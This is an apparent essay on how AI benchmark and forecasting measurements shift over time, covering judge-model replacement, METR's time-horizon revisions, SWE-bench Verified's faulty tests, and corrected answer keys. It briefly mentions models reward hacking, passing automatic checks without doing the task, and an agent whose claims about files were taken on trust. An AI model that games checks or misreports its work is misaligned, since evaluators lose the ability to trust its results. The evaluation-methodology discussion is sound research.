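They found no existing classifier that meets both the reproducibility and validity requirements. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw had released, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service uses a model name ending in "latest", so the model can change while the name stays the same. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have downloadable weights and accept a written policy, but their results then also depend on the policy's wording, and users rarely record which version they used.

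### When the judge is a language model

Many users are replacing Perspective with general language models. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend this to their users. In AI research, a language model that grades other models' answers is called a judge. Unlike Perspective, a judge can consider context and follow a written definition, but its provider can still change or retire it.

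*OneDayAgent* (2026), a paper on an AI agent for long tasks, reports a score of 80.39% for a March run judged by Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. By July this model was no longer available to the researchers, and its successor, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, scored the same run at 77.27%. The newer judge checked whether files existed, while the older one had relied on the agent's claims. The lower score may well be more accurate, but it is not comparable with the scores other agents received from the older judge.

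In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested such replacements more systematically. They had old and new versions of three openly downloadable models score the same machine-learning research proposals, and looked at which proposals each version placed in its top 30%.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score, in standard deviations | Turnover in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
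| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, within the margin of error | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Judges are also inconsistent when they score the same proposal twice. Changing the version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral beyond this noise. Gemma's average score hardly moved, even though the newer version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, so the average is a poor check. The new Mistral judge wrote specific comments on each proposal but gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

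Newer judges can be stricter or more lenient than the ones they replace. Qwen became more lenient, while GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the larger set of proposals. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 trial calls before a switch. If only the average score has changed, the user can adjust the scores. If the ranking has changed, the user needs to rescore everything or keep the old judge. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score should not be used.

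The effect of changing the judge depends on the task. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 99.6% of verdicts across 22 cybersecurity tasks. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, Claude Opus 5 gave consistently higher scores than GPT-5.6 but ranked the models in nearly the same order. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 0.638 with Claude Opus 5 as the judge and 0.530 with GPT-5.6. Changing the judge would therefore change the answer to a question about whether GPT-6 Astra scores above 0.6, but would mostly not affect a question about the models' ranking. In *ProactBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 ranked first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B ranked first with judges from two other companies.

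An update may not even make the judge more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model with human preferences and other reference labels, and found no reliable improvement from one release to the next. The latest release also changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

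Researchers who use a judge over the internet can request a dated version, but this protects them only partly. Some providers return a fingerprint, a code that identifies the system behind each reply, so researchers can detect an update when the code changes. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns that without a fingerprint, a fixed model name cannot rule out a silent change. A judge with downloadable weights avoids both silent changes and closure, because researchers can keep a copy and run it again years later with the original prompt and settings.

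## A measurement revised while forecasts depend on it: METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, tests how well AI models carry out tasks on their own. Its best-known measurement is a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. Forecasters use it to estimate when AI will be able to do days or weeks of work on its own, and some advocates of slowing down AI development have cited it as evidence.

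METR numbers its versions, dates its changes and publishes its data, none of which Jigsaw did for Perspective. Outsiders can see how far each revision moved METR's estimates, but this openness does not protect a forecaster whose question depended on the old figures. During 2026 METR changed the tasks, the software that runs them and the statistical fit, and then added a new set of much longer tasks.

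### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR begins with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a test of success that a program can apply. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, its length is (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours.

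This average excludes people who failed the task. In the original study, they failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. METR has no usable human time for 29% of the tasks in its January 2026 set and uses an expert's estimate instead, according to a reanalysis of the data by Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian.

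Next, METR runs the AI model on every task several times and records each run as a pass or a failure. Its staff also look for reward hacking, where a model passes the automatic check without doing the task as intended, and rescore those runs. METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. For a model with a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task.

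The fitting procedure finds the h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. METR groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so that twenty variants of one problem do not dominate the result. METR repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the families, tasks and runs to get a confidence interval.

A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed on about half of its attempts at tasks that take people two hours. People often misread it as the time the model works, or as an even chance on each task. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and their success rate varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third and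 had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs of one task therefore add little information, and the precision of a horizon depends mostly on how many different tasks METR has near that length.

### Version 1.1 and the models it re-estimated

METR published the first version of its time horizon measurement in March 2025. It used 170 tasks, and METR found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds. METR later applied this version to 33 models, the latest released in November 2025.

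On 29 January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring programs had errors or models could cheat. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, with Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute.

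METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Some were no longer available, some needed too much adaptation to the new software, and others had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR's announcement sets the old and new estimates side by side for seven models, in minutes with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change | Interval, 1.0 | Interval, 1.1 |
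|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 110–1,268 | 170–729 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 68–281 | 117–480 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 48–165 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 44–144 | 58–170 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% | 28–94 | 32–106 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 4.0–16.1 | 1.6–7.5 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 2.5–10.3 | 1.6–6.9 |

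None of these models had changed. Most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals, but this is a weak test because those intervals are so wide. GPT-5's old interval, for example, runs from just over one hour to nearly five.

METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to the new software. These shares are hard to separate because the software's apparent effect depends on which tasks METR uses for the comparison. For OpenAI's o3, switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the horizon from 94 to 78 minutes on the old tasks but raised it from 116 to 119 minutes on the new ones.

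The revision lowered the older models and raised the newer ones, so it also made progress look faster. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 hardly moved, partly because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For recent years the difference was much larger:

| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, 1.0 and 1.1 |
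|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6× and 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6× and 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10× and 17× |

METR describes the change since 2023 as 20% more rapid progress. More exactly, the doubling time is 21% shorter, which means 26% more doublings per year. The two trends also use somewhat different sets of models, so part of the change may come from which models METR left out.

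Using the new version, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It gave this rate as a reason to expect artificial general intelligence within a few years, although it also expected growth to slow. But version 1.0 already showed growth of about tenfold a year for models since 2024. The choice of starting year affects an extrapolation from these figures more than the revision did.

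METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers them enough of an improvement to justify what it calls a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". Versions 1.0 and 1.1 therefore measure slightly different things, though both report the result in minutes of human work.

### Two forecasts that change with the version

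Suppose somebody had asked whether METR would find a time horizon of at least three hours for any model released before September 2025. Under version 1.0 the answer is No, because the highest estimate is 138 minutes, for GPT-5. Version 1.1 raises GPT-5's estimate to 214 minutes, which changes the answer to Yes. A forecaster who had given Yes a 10% chance would receive a Brier score of 0.01 under the old version and 0.81 under the new one.

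Both of GPT-5's confidence intervals include 180 minutes, so METR's data could not establish whether the model's true horizon was above or below that threshold, but the question resolves on the point estimate alone. METR's website could also confuse a resolver, because in August 2026 its methods page presented version 1.1 as current while an answer further down still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the figure from version 1.0.

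The version also changes the predicted date of a future milestone. If a model has a horizon of h minutes and the doubling time is D days, the time until the best horizon reaches 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes, is

days = D × log₂(1,440 / h)

Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 and using the doubling times since 2023, the two versions give:

- Version 1.0: 165.3 × log₂(1,440 / 289) ≈ 383 days
- Version 1.1: 130.8 × log₂(1,440 / 320) ≈ 284 days

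Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, so the projected date for the milestone is 12 December 2026 under version 1.0 and 4 September 2026 under version 1.1. If a forecasting question had a deadline at the end of September, reaching the milestone in time would look unlikely under version 1.0 and likely under version 1.1.

Most of the 99-day difference comes from the doubling time. Changing only the starting level, from 289 to 320 minutes, would bring the date forward by 24 days. Changing only the doubling time would bring it forward by 80. (The two effects overlap slightly, so they do not add up to 99.)

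Both extrapolations soon proved too slow. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The version 1.1 trend would have reached that level 153 days after the release of Opus 4.5, and the version 1.0 trend would have reached it after 217 days. For forecasting this milestone, choosing the better version would have mattered less than anticipating one unusually strong model.

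### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The procedure had included regularisation, a penalty meant to keep a model's parameters from becoming extreme. METR's penalty grew with β², so it favoured a small β and made every curve a little too flat.

The mistake made the estimated horizons too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so METR has to extend its curve beyond most of the data to find the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. If the curve is too flat, it reaches 50% at too long a task length. For a weak model, which fails most tasks, a curve that is too flat reaches 50% at too short a length. METR reported in a research note that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

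METR recorded the correction in its list of changes but kept the name "Time Horizon 1.1". That name can therefore refer to the January estimates, including those in the table above, or to the corrected ones from March. An exact citation needs the date as well.

The correction could also change the answer to the three-hour question back to No, since a 16% reduction would bring GPT-5's estimate from 214 minutes to below 180. GPT-5's reduction was probably smaller because it was no longer among the strongest models by March, but a resolver would have to look up the corrected estimate to be sure.

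The same note examined how much other reasonable choices would change the results. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes was the longest at the time.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a pass | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Use another reasonable curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
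| Leave out publicly available tasks | Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Try to remove random error from the human times | Leading models fall by about 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

The first result looks wrong, since giving Opus 4.6 more passes shortened its 50% horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve can fall more steeply, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. In the same test, the 80% horizon, the task length at which METR predicts success four times out of five, almost doubled to more than two hours.

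METR thinks Opus 4.6's scores on the public tasks are legitimate, though the effect of leaving those tasks out might suggest that the model had seen the answers during training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the tasks. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks that involve improving a program's performance, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR takes the result as a sign of how much a handful of tasks can affect one estimate.

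Most of these changes would lower the recent estimates, but METR found that reasonable choices generally gave results inside the published confidence intervals. It considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. That uncertainty comes from having too few long tasks, so better statistics alone would not remove it.

### A forecast beyond the measurable range

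METR knew by early 2026 that it was running out of hard enough tasks. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, called even the expanded task set "nearly saturated". On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours.

The warning affected a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had made on 14 January. Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Progress might recently have sped up, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

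Interpolating between these percentiles puts about three-quarters of the probability above 16 hours. Readings above 16 hours could show that a model was probably well past the bottom of Cotra's forecast, but could not reliably distinguish 24 hours from 40. Suppose a platform had asked whether the horizon would exceed 40 hours, the upper end of her forecast. Her 20% would score 0.04 if the answer was No and 0.64 if it was Yes, and the measurement could not settle which score was right.

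By 5 March, before METR posted the warning, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too low. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Its time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra guessed that models' time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, "if we could measure this", and doubted that METR could build enough suitable tasks in time.

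Cotra also questioned whether hours remain a sensible unit for tasks that long. Splitting a one-hour bug fix among several people would not help much, but a team can divide a month-long software project into parts. If a model can do all the parts, a horizon of a few weeks might be enough for projects of any size, and further increases in the horizon would mean little. METR already applies a version of this reasoning when it counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour work.

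Cotra expected the argument to hold only partly, because dividing up a large project is difficult and can take months. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring difficulty by the time a large team needs instead of the time one person needs. This might be a better measure, but the new numbers would not be comparable with the old ones. A question about a "100-hour time horizon" could then have two answers, depending on whether the hours were one person's or a team's.

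The warning made some forecasts unresolvable, but METR's measurements could still resolve others, such as whether any model would reach eight hours, which was well within the range of the tasks. METR also does not promise to test every important model, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without an estimate. A strong model that METR never tests has no effect on the answer to a question about the highest horizon METR reports.

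### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It presents tests of publicly available models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The rest of the title is a warning that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The appendices cover the time horizon, how task difficulty is estimated, and a separate modelling method labelled MCI.

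The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker where success depended on judgement. In one task they had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

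Adding longer tasks can raise the ceiling above 16 hours. Adding open-ended tasks makes the test more like real research, where no program can check whether a new direction was a good choice. But a judge has to score open-ended tasks, and a horizon based on those scores may not match one based on automatic checks, even if the tasks take people equally long.

The update may therefore provide a number for judging Cotra's forecast by the end of the year, but that number would come partly from tasks that METR did not have when Cotra made the forecast. A resolver who accepts it assumes that METR would have found a similar value with enough long tasks of the old kind. That assumption is reasonable for a rough verdict, such as that 24 hours was too low, but much weaker if the new estimate falls just above or below one of the forecast's percentiles.

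News reports can add to the confusion between versions. Newsroom America wrote that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. METR's figure in March 2025 was seven months, and four months is close to the doubling time since 2023 in version 1.1. Someone who used the news report to reconstruct what forecasters knew in 2025 would wrongly conclude that they had ignored a much faster trend than METR had published.

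### What held up under reanalysis

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, outside researchers Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's published data to test one of the method's main assumptions, that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time a human needs to complete it. They used the 228 tasks and results from 26 models, and replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve.

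Their curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise by repeatedly leaving out some families of tasks and predicting the results on them. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight-line method's on all 12 measures they used. The improvement was largest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

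The flat region may also help explain why version 1.1 changed the GPT-4 estimates so much. Both GPT-4 models had horizons between 3 and 9 minutes. Where difficulty hardly changes with task length, a small difference in measured ability produces a large difference in the estimated horizon. The falls of 57% and 35% may therefore reflect only a modest change in how well the models did on the tasks. The lower GPT-4 estimates steepened the trend from 2023, so they may have made the acceleration in version 1.1 look larger than it was.

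Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. They also plotted ability itself on a unitless scale, and after rescaling, the plot closely matched METR's original chart. METR's straight-line method may therefore measure general ability on these tasks well even where it estimates minutes poorly. This supports using the chart to compare models, but a forecasting question with a threshold of, say, ten minutes depends on the less reliable estimate in minutes.

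A second reanalysis concerned the human times. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, although it may rest on a few attempts or on an expert's guess. On 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reported what happened when this uncertainty was carried through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons themselves were less stable:

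- Including the uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider.
- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that defeat many people are harder than the successful times suggest.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time is stable because an error that affects all tasks equally has no effect on growth. If every horizon is too long by a factor c, then

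log₂(c × h) = log₂(c) + log₂(h)

The error shifts each point on a logarithmic chart by the same amount, so the line moves up or down but its slope stays the same.

Questions about thresholds lack this protection. With a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 in the time horizon moves the date when models reach 24 hours by 131 × log₂(2.3) ≈ 157 days, or about five months, so a forecaster who knows the growth rate perfectly could still get the year of a milestone wrong.

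The doubling time is also less stable when the tasks change. ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of the human times, but version 1.1 changed the tasks, the software and the selection of models together, and shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%. The November update adds longer tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with length at the same rate. If difficulty levelled off again, for instance between 50 and 200 hours, a small improvement in ability would make horizons appear to jump.

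The doubling time could be biased even with the same tasks. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the measured times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks. This would lower the measured horizons of the newest models most and make growth look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data and has asked METR for the information needed.

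## Benchmarks, surveys and company figures that are outgrown, reworded or restated

METR changed its tasks and gave the results a new version number. SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, has kept its name and its 500 problems since OpenAI published it in August 2024, but a score no longer means what it did then, because newer models have seen some of the answers in training. Other sources keep their names even after someone corrects the answer key, rewords a survey question or counts revenue differently. In all these cases, a resolver still finds a number where they expect one.

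### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty tests

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from an issue that users or developers reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model cannot see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the other checks that the rest of the software still works. The problem counts as solved only if the changed code passes every test.

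OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified because many problems in the original 2023 SWE-bench had vague descriptions or unfair tests. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three people checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500. Most major model announcements then included a score on the new set. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting these scores, and advised other developers to do the same.

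OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 49 problems the tests insisted on one particular solution. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix with another name fails.
- In 26 problems the tests checked for features that the description left out.
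- The other seven had various faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If all of them were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. It used GPT-5 to test three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one problem when given only its identification code. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized roughly which version of the software introduced it.

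The faulty tests lower scores and the exposure in training raises them, so the recent trend is hard to interpret. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the share of failed problems fell by about a quarter, from 25.1% to 19.1%. But if the top models failed all 82 faulty problems at both dates, those problems made up 16.4 points of the failures, and the remaining failures fell from 8.7% to 2.7%, or by more than two-thirds. The true drop is probably between these two estimates, since GPT-5.2's 31 successes suggest that models can pass some of the faulty problems.

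A forecasting question might ask whether any model will score at least 85% on SWE-bench Verified. A model would have to solve 425 problems, but the audit found faults in all but 418. It would therefore have to pass at least seven faulty problems, which is easiest if it has seen the original fixes. The answer therefore depends partly on what was in the training data. With a threshold of 60%, the faulty tests would matter much less, although having seen the fixes could still help.

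OpenAI competes on these scores, so it has an interest in which tests people trust, but its evidence about the tests is easy to check because the problems are public. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch runs only 484 of the 500 problems and made a major upgrade to its test setup in February 2026, so its scores may differ from a developer's. The official leaderboard is a third source of scores. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, noted that its maintainers seldom update it but had just run the current models with a simple agent of their own. A question worded only as "on SWE-bench Verified" leaves the resolver to choose among these sources.

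OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a different set of problems on which its checks found fewer and milder signs of exposure.

### How a test saturates

SWE-bench Verified was approaching saturation when OpenAI abandoned it. Even a test without faults becomes less informative near the top of its range. A simple model of this gives a score that depends on the AI model's ability a and the share f of problems that nobody can solve fairly:

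score = (1 − f) / (1 + e^(−a))

Each step in the table below is an equal improvement in ability.

| Ability a | Score with no faulty problems | Score if 16.4% are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 42% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% |
| 4 | 98% | 82% |

The first step adds 23 points on the sound test and the last adds only three. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that AI progress had slowed, although ability improved by the same amount at each step. On the faulty test, scores level off at 84%, and a reader who didn't know about the faults might think the models had reached the limit of their ability.

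FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, has little room left to measure improvement on its most difficult part, Tier 4. Tier 4 has 43 problems, and Epoch normally tests models on the 41 it has not published. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 98%. That is about what a model would score with one wrong answer out of 41, which would leave even a much better model only one more problem to gain.

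Maintainers usually respond to saturation by writing harder questions. These are also harder to check, because few people know the answers.

### Corrected answers in FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes:

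| Part | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch kept the first version available and recalculated scores for some notable models. According to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. So, as with a change of judge, the correction matters mainly for questions about a fixed score.

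In August 2025, before this correction, the writer Benjamin Todd predicted on a forecasting panel that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The forecast was too low on either version of the benchmark, because models had already passed 32% on the original problems. But the September figure probably comes from version 2, so the 62-point gap between forecast and result overstates the error by however much the corrections raised scores.

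Humanity's Last Exam has a longer history of disputed answers. According to Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created it in response to benchmark saturation, with 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for shares of a $500,000 prize pool. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, later compared the biology and chemistry answers with published literature and concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, and the rules did not require them to check its accuracy fully.

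Scale AI ran its own check in response and found a disagreement rate of 18% on a health-focused subset, or 25% with another way of counting the experts' objections. The gap between 18% and 29% partly reflects how much disagreement it takes to call an answer wrong, which experts can dispute in good faith.

FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of biology and chemistry questions. In February 2026, researchers at Alibaba went further with *HLE-Verified*, a checked and revised version of "Humanity's Last Exam". According to its abstract, the seven models tested on both versions scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised one, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. A model that scored 44% on the original might score above 50% on the revision. The original exam's creators did not make this revision, so a resolver should not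 use it for a question about "Humanity's Last Exam" unless the criteria allow it.

The corrections raised scores in both benchmarks, which makes sense because a wrong answer key mostly lowers the scores of models that answer correctly. A test can also develop errors after release without anyone editing it. OSWorld tests whether AI can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. When those sites changed, the scoring program could no longer find what it was meant to check and underestimated performance on the browser tasks by 28%.

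### Two valid scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. A foundation called ARC Prize maintains the benchmark and runs each model in a test setup, which is software that passes moves back and forth and controls what the model remembers.

The foundation's standard setup gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its other setup, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results from both at several levels of reasoning effort:

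| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning improved Astra's score a lot in the standard setup but hardly at all with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning was turned off. The best adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

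Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Constantin notes that the 7.8% came from the standard setup, in which Astra scored 62.7%. The earlier model would also have done better with different settings. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled its score.

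TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It did so with the adapter, and scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Suppose a question asks whether any model will score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. The answer is Yes with the adapter and No on the standard setup, unless another model reaches 85% on it in December. A forecaster who said 70% would receive a Brier score of 0.09 for a Yes or 0.49 for a No, depending on the setup, which the question may not specify.

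The standard setup is better for comparing companies because it treats all models alike, while the adapter is better for finding out what a model can do because it is closer to how customers use OpenAI's models. A resolver could not choose between them by looking for ARC Prize's official results, since the foundation published both. The foundation also runs a separate competition, where the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

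### A survey question with new wording

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the question was then changed to ask about use "in any business function". A bakery that used AI only to screen job applicants or do its accounts could now answer Yes, but should probably have answered No under the old wording.

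The share of businesses using AI rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025 under the old question, and was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026 under the new one. The old series had been rising by about a quarter of a point a month, and at that rate it would have reached nearly 11% in December. The other 6 points or more of the increase come mostly from the new wording, unless adoption suddenly sped up that autumn.

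A forecaster following the old trend would have given a low probability to the figure reaching 15% by March 2026. The survey's name and publisher stayed the same, so a resolver reading the latest figure would have answered Yes.

The bureau's staff disagreed about the change. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* recounts a conversation with a Census economist who opposed it because it would mean starting again and losing the trend from 2023 to 2025. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, supports the new wording and argues that back-office uses should count. Its case is strong for anyone who wants to know how many businesses use AI today, but it goes too far in calling the earlier data essentially worthless, because they still show how quickly one kind of use grew. The writer Dror Poleg plots the two wordings as separate series on a page of economic charts,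 dates the break to 17 November 2025, and warns readers not to treat the whole jump as growth.

### OpenAI's revenue, counted two ways

Companies can also restate a figure without changing its name. AI companies often report annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. A company with $4 billion of sales in one month would have annualised revenue of $48 billion. For a private company, the public often knows this number only from what executives tell investors and investors tell journalists.

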